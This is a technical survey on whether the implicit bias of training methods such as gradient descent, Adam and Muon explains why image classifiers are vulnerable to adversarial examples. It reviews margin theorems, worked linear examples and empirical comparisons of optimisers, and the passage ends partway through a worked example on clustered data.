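# Implicit bias of neural networks and adversarial vulnerability: the evidence so far

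## What is the hypothesis, and what would count as evidence for it?

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a deep network that classifies images well can misclassify an image after a deliberately chosen change too small for a person to see. An input altered to cause such an error is called an adversarial example. Researchers have since proposed many explanations and partial defences, but they still disagree about the explanations.

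One possible explanation for adversarial vulnerability is the implicit bias of training. A modern network usually has far more adjustable weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the training data. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach particular solutions among these, without an explicit rule favoring them. According to the hypothesis, this bias leads networks to rely on features of the input that tiny perturbations can overturn, even where a more robust network would have fit the same data. If so, much of the vulnerability comes from the training method, and a different method might remove it without new data.

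### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the norm used to measure its size. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose an attacker shifts every number by 8/255, which is eight brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The perturbation's l-infinity norm (its largest absolute entry) is then about 0.03, its l2 norm (Euclidean length) is about 1.7, and its l1 norm (the sum of absolute entries) is about 96. A claim of robustness therefore means little without the norm and the budget ε, the largest perturbation size allowed.

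The robust radius of a network at an input is the size of the smallest perturbation, in a stated norm, that changes its prediction there. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly when an attacker may perturb each one within a fixed budget. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly without an attack. Calculating the robust radius exactly is impractical for large networks, so researchers usually run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly. An attack can miss a perturbation that would change the prediction, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, and a weak attack can make it far too high.

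The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), turns the machinery of training around. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. PGD holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Under the l-infinity norm each step is

x′ = P[ x + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)) ]

where x is the current image, y its true label, α the step size and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixels. Every pixel moves by α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection P then pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value, and the attacker repeats the step. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a wrong label and lowers the loss for that label instead.

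Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, ran a targeted attack of this sort on two copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The attack took 100 steps of size ε/10. One copy had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training, which perturbs the training images to raise the loss and teaches the network the correct labels for the perturbed versions. The adversarial training used seven attack steps and a budget of 8/255.

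| CIFAR-10 accuracy | No attack | ε = 3/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial training | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |

The ordinary network is nearly useless when an attack can change each pixel by three brightness steps. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that a smaller network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 83.5% to 0.0% under a 50-step attack, so the problem isn't limited to one architecture. Adversarial training helps a great deal, but the adversarially trained network still misclassifies more than a third of the images under perturbations of the size it was trained on.

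Stronger defences do better but do not solve the problem. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled results for 98 defended CIFAR-10 models under AutoAttack. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes AutoAttack as the standard benchmark, an ensemble of four attacks, two of them variants of PGD. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the 98 models average 53.4% robust accuracy, and the best reaches 75.28%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that four strong defended models have between 42% and 62% accuracy under attack at half that budget on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with a thousand classes.

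Robust accuracy is also a narrow measure, because a network can be stable inside a small ball around ordinary photographs and still not classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated images that pairs of these defended models labeled differently with high confidence, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the images generated from its pairings, a given model matched individual people's choices about half the time, which is chance.

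### Implicit bias

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers. It computes a weighted sum w·x of its inputs and predicts from the sign. If there are more input dimensions than training examples, then typically infinitely many directions of w classify every example correctly, and the loss does not specify which one to choose. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes a proof by Daniel Soudry and colleagues that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the logistic loss converges to the direction that separates the two classes with the widest gap. This happens because each update adds a combination of the training inputs to w, with the most weight on the examples with the smallest outputs, so the examples closest to the boundary come to dominate.

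The bias depends on the training method and the architecture. Vardi's survey describes how some linear networks with restricted weight matrices converge to sparse solutions that use few inputs, and how linear regression under the squared loss converges to the solution nearest to its starting point. "Implicit bias" therefore refers to several tendencies, and the hypothesis has to specify which one makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. Most theoretical work attributes the vulnerability to the tendency towards wide margins.

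Researchers mostly study implicit bias as a benefit. Most weight settings that fit the training data do badly on new data, and Vardi presents the bias as the likely reason why trained networks generalise anyway. According to the hypothesis, the same bias also causes a serious defect, adversarial vulnerability.

### The margin theorem for nonlinear networks

The central result for networks with hidden layers comes from *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) and *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020). The setting is binary classification, where training inputs x₁, …, xₙ have labels yᵢ of +1 or −1. A network with weights θ outputs N(θ; x) and predicts the sign of that output, so yᵢN(θ; xᵢ) is positive exactly when the network classifies example i correctly.

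The theorem has three main conditions. First, the network must be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks, whose units output the larger of zero and a weighted sum of their inputs, are homogeneous if they have no skip connections and no bias terms after the first layer. Second, the loss on each example must be exponential, e^(−z), or logistic, ln(1 + e^(−z)), or have a similar tail, where z = yᵢN(θ; xᵢ). Third, the total training loss must at some point fall below the loss of a single example with output zero, which is 1 for the exponential loss and ln 2 for the logistic. From then on, the network classifies every training example correctly, since a single misclassified example would add at least that much loss.

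Under these conditions gradient flow drives the loss to zero, and the weights grow without limit because no finite weights give zero loss and scaling up a correct network always lowers the loss. The direction of the weights, θ/‖θ‖, converges, and for a homogeneous network this direction determines every prediction. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction circles forever, but Ji and Telgarsky proved that this cannot happen with the usual network layers.

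The limiting direction is that of a KKT point (named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

Minimising the weight norm while keeping every yᵢN(θ; xᵢ) at least 1 is equivalent to maximising the parameter-space margin, which is the smallest yᵢN(θ; xᵢ) over the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L. Any weight direction that classifies the training set correctly can be scaled until the smallest yᵢN(θ; xᵢ) is exactly 1, and a direction with a larger margin reaches 1 at a smaller norm.

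A KKT point meets the first-order conditions for a solution. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) lists them: all the constraints hold; the weights satisfy θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇N(θ; xᵢ), where the gradient is with respect to the weights and every λᵢ is at least zero; and λᵢ is zero for every example whose correct-class output exceeds 1. This means that only examples whose correct-class output is exactly 1 can contribute to the final weights. Any true optimum meets these conditions, but so do other points, just as the slope of a landscape is zero at a saddle as well as at the bottom of a valley. A KKT point need not even be a local optimum, as Vardi notes, so "training maximises the margin" is a convenient overstatement.

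The theorem also describes a limit that practical training may never approach. Lyu and Li's proof for ReLU networks covers gradient flow, and their version for finite steps needs smoother units. A bigger problem for the hypothesis is that the theorem does not apply to ResNet-50, the fragile network in the table above, because it has skip connections. Ji and Telgarsky observed margins settling in DenseNet, which also has skip connections, but this is an experimental finding without a proof.

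### Why the parameter-space margin is not a distance

Smorodinsky and colleagues define a second quantity, the robustness margin, which is the smallest distance that any training input must move before the network misclassifies it. This is the margin that matters for attacks. It measures the output relative to how steeply the output changes as the input moves, whereas the parameter-space margin measures the output relative to the size of the weights. Lyu and Li connect the two through a Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of movement in the input. The parameter-space margin divided by that constant is a lower bound on the l2 distance to the decision boundary. Because this is only a lower bound, a network with a larger bound than another can still be less robust.

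A network can have a larger parameter-space margin than another and still be less robust, as a small example shows. There are sixteen training inputs in sixteen dimensions, each equal to 1 in its own coordinate and 0 elsewhere, with eight labelled +1 and eight labelled −1. One network has two ReLU units. The first adds up the coordinates of the +1 examples, the second adds up those of the −1 examples, and the output is the first minus the second. Another network has sixteen ReLU units, one for each coordinate x, which compute max(0, 2x − 1). Its output is the sum of the units for the +1 examples minus the sum of the units for the −1 examples. Both networks output exactly +1 or −1, correctly, on all sixteen inputs. The squared weights, including biases, sum to 18 in the two-unit network and 96 in the sixteen-unit one, so the two-unit network has over five times the parameter-space margin (1/18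 against 1/96). But a perturbation of l2 length 0.25 is enough to move any training input to the two-unit network's decision boundary, by lowering the eight coordinates of the input's own class by 1/16 and raising the other eight by 1/16. The sixteen-unit network still classifies every training input correctly under any perturbation shorter than 0.5.

The two-unit network needs less total weight because its units are shared between examples, but this sharing makes its output sensitive to all sixteen coordinates at once. The arithmetic establishes only that the two margins can rank networks differently. Whether gradient flow ends at the fragile kind of network has to be proved separately.

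They can also agree. Smorodinsky and colleagues analyse a network with two ReLU units and two training points, at −1 and +1 on a line. Gradient flow places the boundary at 0, as far from both points as possible. With ordinary gradient descent, for almost every initialization, the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only as 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps, so halving that distance requires squaring t.

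### The hypothesis as a chain

Stated in full, the hypothesis has five links.

1. Several settings of the weights fit the training data.
2. The training method reaches one sort of setting systematically.
3. A network with those weights relies on particular features, where a feature is any function of the input that carries information about the label.
4. A more robust network that fits the same data exists.
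5. Attacks succeed by changing the features on which the trained network relies.

Few people would dispute that a large network can fit its training data in many ways, but each of the hypothesis's other claims could be false independently of the others. If two classes contain nearly identical inputs, no accurate network can have a large robust radius on them, however it was trained. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, therefore insist that any test of the idea use well-separated data. It also matters whether training favors fragile features or the data simply contain them.

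Adversarial training partly supports the claim that a more robust network exists. With it, the same ResNet-50 architecture can withstand attacks 61.6% of the time instead of 0.7%. The support is partial because the more robust networks do worse on the original task. Bunzel found that defended CIFAR-10 models average 7.6 percentage points less clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture. The hypothesis requires a robust network that fits the training data as well as an ordinary one does, and these test accuracies don't show whether such a network exists.

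The claim about how attacks work can also be challenged. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of their ordinary network from different random starts and checked whether attacks on the original also shifted the copies' joint output. They scored the shift so that 0 means no change and 1 means a change as large as that between two clean images of the classes concerned. About 40% of successful attacks scored below 0.10 at a budget of 3/255, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. The low-scoring attacks had exploited something peculiar to one network, and a weakness that varies with the random start is hard to attribute to features that training systematically favours. So the fifth link may hold for large perturbations but fail for many of the smallest ones.

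### Three kinds of evidence

A proof in a simplified model can test the whole chain at once, because the mathematician chooses the data and therefore knows which features exist and which networks are possible. For example, Frei and colleagues proved that for two-layer ReLU networks on clustered data, a robust network exists but gradient flow converges to a fragile one. No measurement on real networks is as conclusive about which of the possible solutions training reaches. However, such proofs are far from practice, since they assume shallow networks, artificial data and, in most cases, unlimited training time. They establish that the mechanism is possible, but how much of a ResNet-50's fragility it explains is an empirical question.

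Correlations in trained networks bear on the third and fifth links. Researchers can measure which features a network uses, then test whether networks that use different features differ in robustness, or whether successful perturbations act on the features a network uses. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı et al., 2025) compared 326 ImageNet models and found that those which classify more by shape and less by texture tend to be more robust to attack. This result fits the hypothesis, but it fits equally well with the view that the data or the architecture determine both properties. A correlation cannot show that the training method selected the features or that a better network was available.

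To test those claims in real networks, researchers need to hold the data and architecture fixed, change something that alters which solution training reaches, and see whether robustness changes too. It is hard to do this without changing anything besides the bias. In 11 matched pairs of models, Hesse and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the share of decisions based on shape from 0.29 to 0.72, and accuracy under attack, relative to clean accuracy, from 0.12 to 0.52. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that when logistic regression is trained on l-infinity perturbations, gradient descent converges to the direction with the widest margin after the attack, so changing the training does change the solution selected. But adversarial training makes robustness part of the objective. Its success therefore suggests that more robust solutions can be reached, but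 is only weak evidence about whether implicit bias keeps ordinary training from reaching them.

Some training recipes raise robustness without explicitly including perturbations. Hesse and colleagues report that, across 19 architectures, the longest of three modern recipes raised relative robustness from 0.12 to 0.47. Those recipes combine changes to the loss, data augmentation, optimiser and length of training, so this comparison cannot show which change caused the improvement.

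Sharpness-aware minimisation is a cleaner case. It seeks weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. Crawford and colleagues retrained their ResNet-50 this way with the other settings unchanged. At a perturbation size of 3/255, its robust accuracy rose from 3.7% to 7.5%, and the share of successful attacks that exploited a quirk of that particular network fell from about 40% to 16%. The l-infinity perturbation needed to change the features shared across copies stayed at 0.013 on average, compared with 0.051 for the adversarially trained network. The retraining therefore changed the solution and reduced part of its vulnerability, but left the shared features as fragile as before. A gain in robust accuracy is weak evidence for the hypothesis unless the experimenter also measures the features.

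## If training maximises a margin, why are networks not robust?

Gradient descent tends towards wide margins, and a wide margin sounds like protection against attack. For a linear classifier it is exactly that. When an attacker adds a perturbation δ to an input x, the output moves from w·x to w·x + w·δ. Among all perturbations of Euclidean length ε, the most damaging one lies along w and takes ε‖w‖₂ off the correct-class output y(w·x). The prediction flips when ε reaches

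y(w·x) / ‖w‖₂

which is therefore the l2 robust radius. When some linear classifier fits all the training data, gradient descent approaches the widest-gap direction, as Soudry and colleagues proved, and this direction makes the smallest radius in the training set as large as possible. No other linear classifier through the origin withstands larger l2 perturbations of all the training examples.

Adversarial training changes little in this setting except the speed of convergence. Li, Fang and colleagues proved in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that training a linear classifier on l2 perturbations leads to the same direction as ordinary training, provided the perturbations are smaller than the widest achievable margin. Their bound on the misalignment with the widest-margin direction shrinks only as log n / log t for ordinary gradient descent,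 with n examples and t steps, but roughly as 1/√t for adversarial training with a well-chosen perturbation size.

So for linear classifiers under l2 attack, the implicit bias of gradient descent favours robustness, contrary to the hypothesis. The result is different when the attacker uses another norm.

### Each optimiser maximises its own margin

For any norm, the worst perturbation of size ε lowers the correct-class output by ε times the dual norm of w, which is the largest value of w·δ over perturbations δ of size 1. The robust radius is y(w·x) divided by that dual norm. The l2 norm is its own dual. An l-infinity attacker can move every coordinate by ε in the direction that lowers the output, so the output falls by ε times the l1 norm of w, the sum of the absolute weights. An l1 attacker does best by changing only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, so the output falls by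 ε times the l-infinity norm of w.

The choice of optimiser also affects which margin training maximises. Steepest descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given step length, so the step depends on the norm used to measure length. With the l2 norm, it is ordinary gradient descent. With the l-infinity norm, it is sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. With the l1 norm, it is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient. In 2018 Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues proved that on separable data with the exponential loss, each method maximises the margin in its own norm, meaning the smallest y(w·x) divided by that norm of w.

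In *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021), Faghri, Gowal and colleagues combined this theorem with the formula for the robust radius. They call a classifier maximally robust if it classifies every training example correctly under the largest possible perturbation budget. Steepest descent in a given norm converges to the linear classifier that is maximally robust in the dual norm. Gradient descent thus protects best against l2 attacks, coordinate descent against l-infinity attacks and sign descent against l1 attacks.

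For example, suppose every input is y times the vector (1, 0.1, …, 0.1), with one strong coordinate and a hundred weak ones. The loss gradient is always a negative multiple of this vector, so each method, started from zero weights, reaches its final direction in the first step. Gradient descent makes the weights proportional to the vector. If the weights equal the vector, the correct-class output is 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2 and the Euclidean length of the weights is √2, so the l2 radius is 1.41. But the weights add up to 11, so the l-infinity radius is only 2/11, or 0.18. The same arithmetic gives the other entries.

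| Training method | Strong weight | Each weak weight | l1 radius | l2 radius | l-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Coordinate descent | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sign descent | 1 | 1 | 11.00 | 1.09 | 0.11 |

All three classifiers fit the data perfectly. Compared with the classifier that uses only the strong coordinate, the one found by gradient descent has a 41% larger l2 radius, but its l-infinity radius is more than four fifths smaller. The weak coordinates cause this loss because each adds only a little evidence about the label while giving an l-infinity attacker another coordinate to change. A shift of 0.18 in each coordinate lowers the strong one only to 0.82 but reverses the sign of every weak one.

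In this toy problem, every part of the hypothesis holds for l-infinity attacks. Several solutions fit the data, and gradient descent systematically reaches one that relies on fragile coordinates, which the attack exploits, even though a more robust solution exists. For l2 attacks on the same classifier, the hypothesis is false because no solution is more robust. Whether implicit bias makes a linear model fragile therefore depends on the attack.

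The mismatch between l2 and l-infinity robustness grows with the input dimension. An l2 radius of r guarantees an l-infinity radius of only r/√d when the input has d coordinates, and for CIFAR-10 √d is about 55.

Faghri and colleagues checked the theory on synthetic separable data with more dimensions than examples. For each of the three attack norms, the predicted optimiser reached the maximally robust classifier, and the differences between optimisers grew with the ratio of dimensions to examples. Adversarial training found this classifier only when run at the maximal budget, which nobody knows in advance. Adding a vanishingly small penalty on the appropriate norm of the weights also found it, and did not require knowing the budget.

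### Robust on the training set

The maximally robust linear classifier for a dataset may still have a tiny robustness radius. The guarantee also covers only the training examples. Khoury (2019), in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, analyses a linear problem in which this second limitation matters.

In Khoury's data, the first coordinate of every input equals its label and two more coordinates are always 1. Each training example also has its own private coordinates, which are zero for all other examples. Positive examples have one private coordinate and negative examples have five. With the squared loss, gradient descent converges to the solution with the smallest l2 norm, which puts some weight on the private coordinates because they help to separate the training examples. Those coordinates carry no information about a new input, but an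 attacker can perturb them. As the training set grows, the radius on new inputs tends to 1 in l2 and to 1/4 in l-infinity. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has radius 1 in both norms. For negative examples, this classifier is slightly more robust than the gradient descent solution even in l2, where gradient descent is supposed to be optimal.

Khoury also considers adaptive methods such as Adam and RMSProp, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight. On this problem their l2 radius falls as 1/√n and their l-infinity radius as 1/n. The comparison is uneven, though, because the adaptive solution labels every new input positive and so has little accuracy to lose. Khoury found the l-infinity result surprising because the adaptive solution has a small l-infinity weight norm. But by the dual-norm rule, a small l-infinity weight norm protects against l1 attacks, not l-infinity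 attacks.

### Architecture changes the norm

Gradient descent does not always maximise the l2 margin, even for models that compute a linear function. A diagonal linear network writes each effective weight as wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² and trains u and v. The smallest value of uᵢ² + vᵢ² that produces a given wᵢ is |wᵢ|, reached when one of the two parameters is zero. Minimising the l2 norm of the parameters therefore minimises the l1 norm of the effective weights. In the example above, the minimum-norm solution would use only the strong coordinate and have an l-infinity radius of 1, although the network can represent the same functions as before.

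Convolution has a comparable effect in the Fourier domain, where a weight vector becomes a list of coefficients, one for each frequency. Gunasekar and colleagues studied linear convolutional networks, in which circular convolutions with filters as long as the input are followed by a linear layer, with no nonlinearity. Convolution multiplies Fourier coefficients, so in a network with L layers, each coefficient of the overall weight vector is a product of L factors, one from each layer. For a product of size c, the sum of the factors' squared sizes is smallest when every factor has size c^(1/L), which gives a sum of L·c^(2/L). Minimising the parameter norm therefore means minimising the sum of |ŵₖ|^(2/L), where ŵₖ is the overall coefficient at frequency k.

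With two layers, this sum is the l1 norm of the Fourier coefficients, so gradient descent tends towards classifiers that use few frequencies. With more layers, the penalty favours sparsity more strongly, but the theorem guarantees only a first-order stationary point. Fully connected linear networks, by contrast, have an l2 bias at any depth.

Faghri and colleagues applied the dual-norm rule to the two-layer case and found that gradient descent converges to the classifier most robust to perturbations whose largest Fourier coefficient is bounded. Their simulated networks slowly approached this solution. But when they attacked deep nonlinear CIFAR-10 models under the same constraint, even models with strong defences had almost no accuracy at a budget of 20/255.

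The linear results therefore do not transfer directly to ordinary networks. The margin that training widens depends on both the optimiser and the architecture. For ReLU networks, it is also a margin in parameter space, to which the dual-norm rule does not apply.

### The bias persists under adversarial training

Adversarial training specifies which attack to resist, but the solution still depends partly on the optimiser. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear classifiers trained on worst-case perturbations by steepest descent with infinitely small steps. Among the solutions that classify the perturbed training set correctly, training converges to the one that is smallest in the optimiser's norm. Equivalently, it minimises a mixture of the optimiser's norm and the dual of the attack norm, with more weight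 on the dual norm as the perturbation budget grows. Li and colleagues had earlier found the same mixture for gradient descent.

The example with a hundred weak coordinates illustrates the theorem. If gradient descent trains on l-infinity perturbations of size ε, the strong weight is proportional to 1 − ε and each weak weight to 0.1 − ε, or zero once ε reaches 0.1. At ε = 0.05 the l-infinity radius rises only from 0.18 to 0.24. At ε = 0.1 the weak weights are zero and the radius is 1, ten times the training budget. Sign descent at ε = 0.05 still weights all coordinates equally, and its radius stays at 0.11. Coordinate descent has radius 1 throughout. The choice of optimiser matters a great deal at small budgets but not at large ones. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that every method has the same solution at the largest budget a dataset permits.

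Simulations tested whether this affects generalisation to new data. They trained linear models with gradient descent or coordinate descent, and diagonal networks with gradient descent, on random inputs labelled by a fixed "teacher" vector. All attacks used the l-infinity norm. When both the teacher and the inputs had 512 non-zero entries on average, the methods generalised about equally well without perturbations. Under adversarial training with few examples, gradient descent on the linear model fell more than 20 percentage points behind. The "price" in the paper's title refers to this loss of robustness from a bias that does no visible harm in ordinary training.

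Matching the optimiser to the attack does not always help. Coordinate descent had no advantage when the teacher was dense and the inputs were sparse. When the teacher was sparse, with about four non-zero entries, coordinate descent did better even without perturbations, and adversarial training increased its advantage. A bias towards few non-zero weights hurts when the correct rule needs many, and the resulting errors can outweigh the benefit of a better margin on the training set.

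The evidence from neural networks is weaker and less consistent. Tsilivis and colleagues used gradient descent or sign descent to train ReLU networks with one hidden layer to tell the digits 2 and 7 apart in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Without perturbations, the choice of method made little difference. With l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.2, both methods classified every perturbed training image correctly, but sign descent's robust test accuracy was 4.11 percentage points higher, averaged over three runs. For convolutional networks on all ten digits, gradient descent did better, and its lead grew as the training set shrank or the allowed perturbation increased.

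Direct extrapolation from linear models would predict that sign descent gives the least robustness to l-infinity attacks, but in the fully connected network it gave the most. The choice of optimiser therefore affects robustness in these networks, but the linear theory could not have predicted which one would work best.

### Adam and Muon

Most large networks now train with optimisers more complicated than gradient descent. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If the gradients are steady, this ratio is close to +1 or −1, so researchers often treat Adam as a smoothed form of sign descent. Muon, a newer optimiser, works on whole weight matrices. It replaces the averaged gradient with a matrix that has the same singular vectors but singular values all equal to 1. This makes it a form of steepest descent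 in the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the margin theorems to Adam and Muon. When the direction of the weights converges, Adam approaches a KKT point for maximising the l-infinity margin in parameter space, and Muon approaches one for maximising a margin based on the spectral norms of the layers. The result requires smooth units, which excludes ordinary ReLU networks but allows squared ReLUs. It also requires a learning rate that shrinks faster than t^(1/L − 1), where L is the degree of homogeneity, usually the depth. For a three-layer network with L = 3, the rate must shrink faster than t^(−2/3).

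The conclusion changes for common schedules, which decay more slowly or not at all. In *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026), the same researchers considered learning rates proportional to t^α. When α exceeds 1/L − 1/2, as it does for a constant learning rate in any network with more than two layers (L > 2), Adam no longer maximises a fixed margin. They proved for deep linear networks that no single norm describes the solutions Adam reaches across all datasets and starting points. The relative sizes of Adam's scaling factors settle to values that depend on the history of the run, after which Adam resembles gradient descent with a separate, fixed learning rate for each weight. It then tends towards maximising an l2 margin whose weighting differs from run to run. For some datasets of two examples, they could vary the final direction continuously by changing only the starting point.

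An optimiser's implicit bias also depends on how it is implemented. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) analysed Muon as it is run in practice, with five steps of an approximate matrix calculation and a constant of 10⁻⁷ that prevents division by zero. In linear classification, this version converges to the same solution as gradient descent, the one with the widest margin in the Frobenius norm (the l2 norm of all the matrix entries). As training proceeds, the gradient shrinks until the constant dominates the denominator, and the update becomes proportional to the gradient. Earlier work found that the analogous constant in Adam leads to an l2 bias for the same reason. Few training runs last until gradients are that small, so these limits may describe neither the idealised optimiser nor the deployed network.

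Knowing that a network was trained with Adam or Muon is therefore not enough to predict which margin it approaches, and the effect on robustness has to be measured.

### Measured differences between optimisers

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, trained networks on seven datasets with two adaptive methods, Adam and RMSProp, and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples. The three methods had similar accuracy on clean data, but SGD had the highest average accuracy under Gaussian noise, l2 attacks and l-infinity attacks on all seven datasets. Its lead over the better adaptive method ranged from 3.5 percentage points on a dataset of house numbers to 16.4 on Caltech101, a collection of object photographs. On CIFAR-10 the averages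 were 63.2% for SGD, 57.7% for Adam and 56.5% for RMSProp. These figures do not show that SGD makes networks robust at standard perturbation sizes, because the averages mix noise with attacks and the perturbation sizes were chosen separately for each dataset.

To explain the difference, Ma and colleagues analysed linear regression on inputs with three frequency components, one of which is always zero in the data. The weight on that component doesn't affect the training loss, but a nonzero value enlarges the weight vector and makes the model more vulnerable to l2 attacks. Gradient descent leaves this weight at its starting value, while sign descent changes it because taking the sign of each pixel's gradient mixes the frequencies. In their simulation, the expected loss under attack was 1.146 times as high for sign descent as for gradient descent. The effect is modest and depends on initialisation,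 because gradient descent reaches the most robust solution only if the unused weight starts at zero.

For deep networks, they multiplied bounds on each layer's sensitivity to get an upper bound on the whole network's sensitivity. SGD had the smallest bound on every dataset, which is consistent with their account. But the bound is a poor guide to the size of the effect. On CIFAR-100 it was 40.4 for SGD and 41.7 for RMSProp, a difference of about 3%, while robust accuracy differed by 8 points. On two datasets it ranked Adam and RMSProp in the wrong order.

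If Adam behaves like sign descent, linear margin theory predicts SGD's greater robustness than Adam to l2 attacks. SGD's greater robustness to l-infinity attacks is compatible with the theory, since gradient descent is always at least as robust as sign descent when there is a single training example, but this isn't guaranteed with many examples. The theory also predicts that sign-like methods should be more robust to l1 attacks. That would be a more telling test, but Ma and colleagues' main comparison did not include l1 attacks.

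In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured l1 robustness, but only after adversarial training. They trained five architectures on CIFAR-10 with SGD, Muon and AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate weight penalty. The table gives accuracy for networks trained on l-infinity perturbations of 8/255, then attacked in that norm or with l1 perturbations of size 12. Each figure comes from the checkpoint with the best l-infinity robustness on a validation set. The first three architectures are convolutional and the last two are vision transformers.

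| Architecture | l-infinity: SGD | l-infinity: AdamW | l-infinity: Muon | l1: SGD | l1: AdamW | l1: Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.8% | 39.6% | 43.9% | 8.1% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 44.1% | 42.5% | 46.7% | 8.0% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 41.1% | 42.6% | 46.6% | 8.3% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| ViT-B | 31.0% | 12.1% | 30.4% | 32.6% | 4.5% | 28.0% |
| ViT-L | 34.3% | 12.9% | 31.8% | 35.0% | 10.4% | 28.7% |

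AdamW beats SGD against l1 attacks only on the smallest network. The transformer results are weak evidence about implicit bias, because clean accuracy was below 20% and the margin theorems assume that training succeeds. Training did succeed on the two larger convolutional networks, and there AdamW was clearly worse than SGD against l1 attacks, although the linear theory predicts the opposite. These results don't support the linear theory's most distinctive prediction, though they don't cleanly refute it, because training on l-infinity perturbations changes the objective and AdamW's weight penalty adds an explicit preference to the implicit one.

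Muon's results are no easier to explain as a margin effect. It did best against l-infinity attacks on the wide convolutional networks but worse than SGD on the other three architectures. On ImageNet, after training on both l-infinity and l1 perturbations, accuracy under l-infinity attack was 22.2% for SGD, 19.0% for Muon and 7.6% for AdamW. Yan and colleagues caution that Muon may need more tuning at this scale. Their theory bounds the spectral norm of each layer under Muon, but with their weight penalty of 0.0005 the bound is about 2,000, which is far too loose to explain a difference of a few points.

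Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) did better than Muon in most direct comparisons, even though it is not steepest descent in any fixed norm. The comparisons covered WideResNet-34-10 and ViT-B, each with four kinds of adversarial training. At the best checkpoint, SAM had higher accuracy in six of the eight cases against an attacker free to choose among the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. SAM needs an extra gradient calculation at every step.

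The timing of the gains also fits poorly with an explanation based on margins, because the theorems describe the end of training and accuracy under attack peaked earlier. Between the best checkpoint and the last, the l-infinity accuracy of the SGD-trained WideResNet-34-10 fell from 44.1% to 37.2%, and that of the ImageNet model fell from 22.2% to 8.4%, a decline known as robust overfitting. If a parameter-space margin is still growing in that phase, its growth isn't preventing the loss of robustness on new images.

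## Does gradient descent provably choose fragile networks when robust ones exist?

Yes, gradient descent converges to fragile two-layer ReLU networks on certain kinds of well-separated data, even when robust ones exist. Three papers prove versions of this. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) considers training points that are nearly orthogonal (almost at right angles to one another). Frei and colleagues extended the result to clusters of points and to inputs outside the training set. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tracks gradient descent over a finite number of steps and works out what each hidden unit learns. In these papers, a feature is the direction of a training point or cluster centre in input space.

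### A worked example

Suppose the inputs have d = 10,000 coordinates and form k = 100 clusters, 50 labelled +1 and 50 labelled −1. The cluster centres are orthogonal, each has length √d = 100, and there is no noise, so every input equals the centre of its cluster. An input's component is 100 along the direction of its own centre and 0 along the other 99. Any two centres are 141.4 apart. The midpoint between two centres with opposite labels is 70.7 from each, and a classifier can give it only one label, so no classifier can have a robust radius above 70.7 on both.

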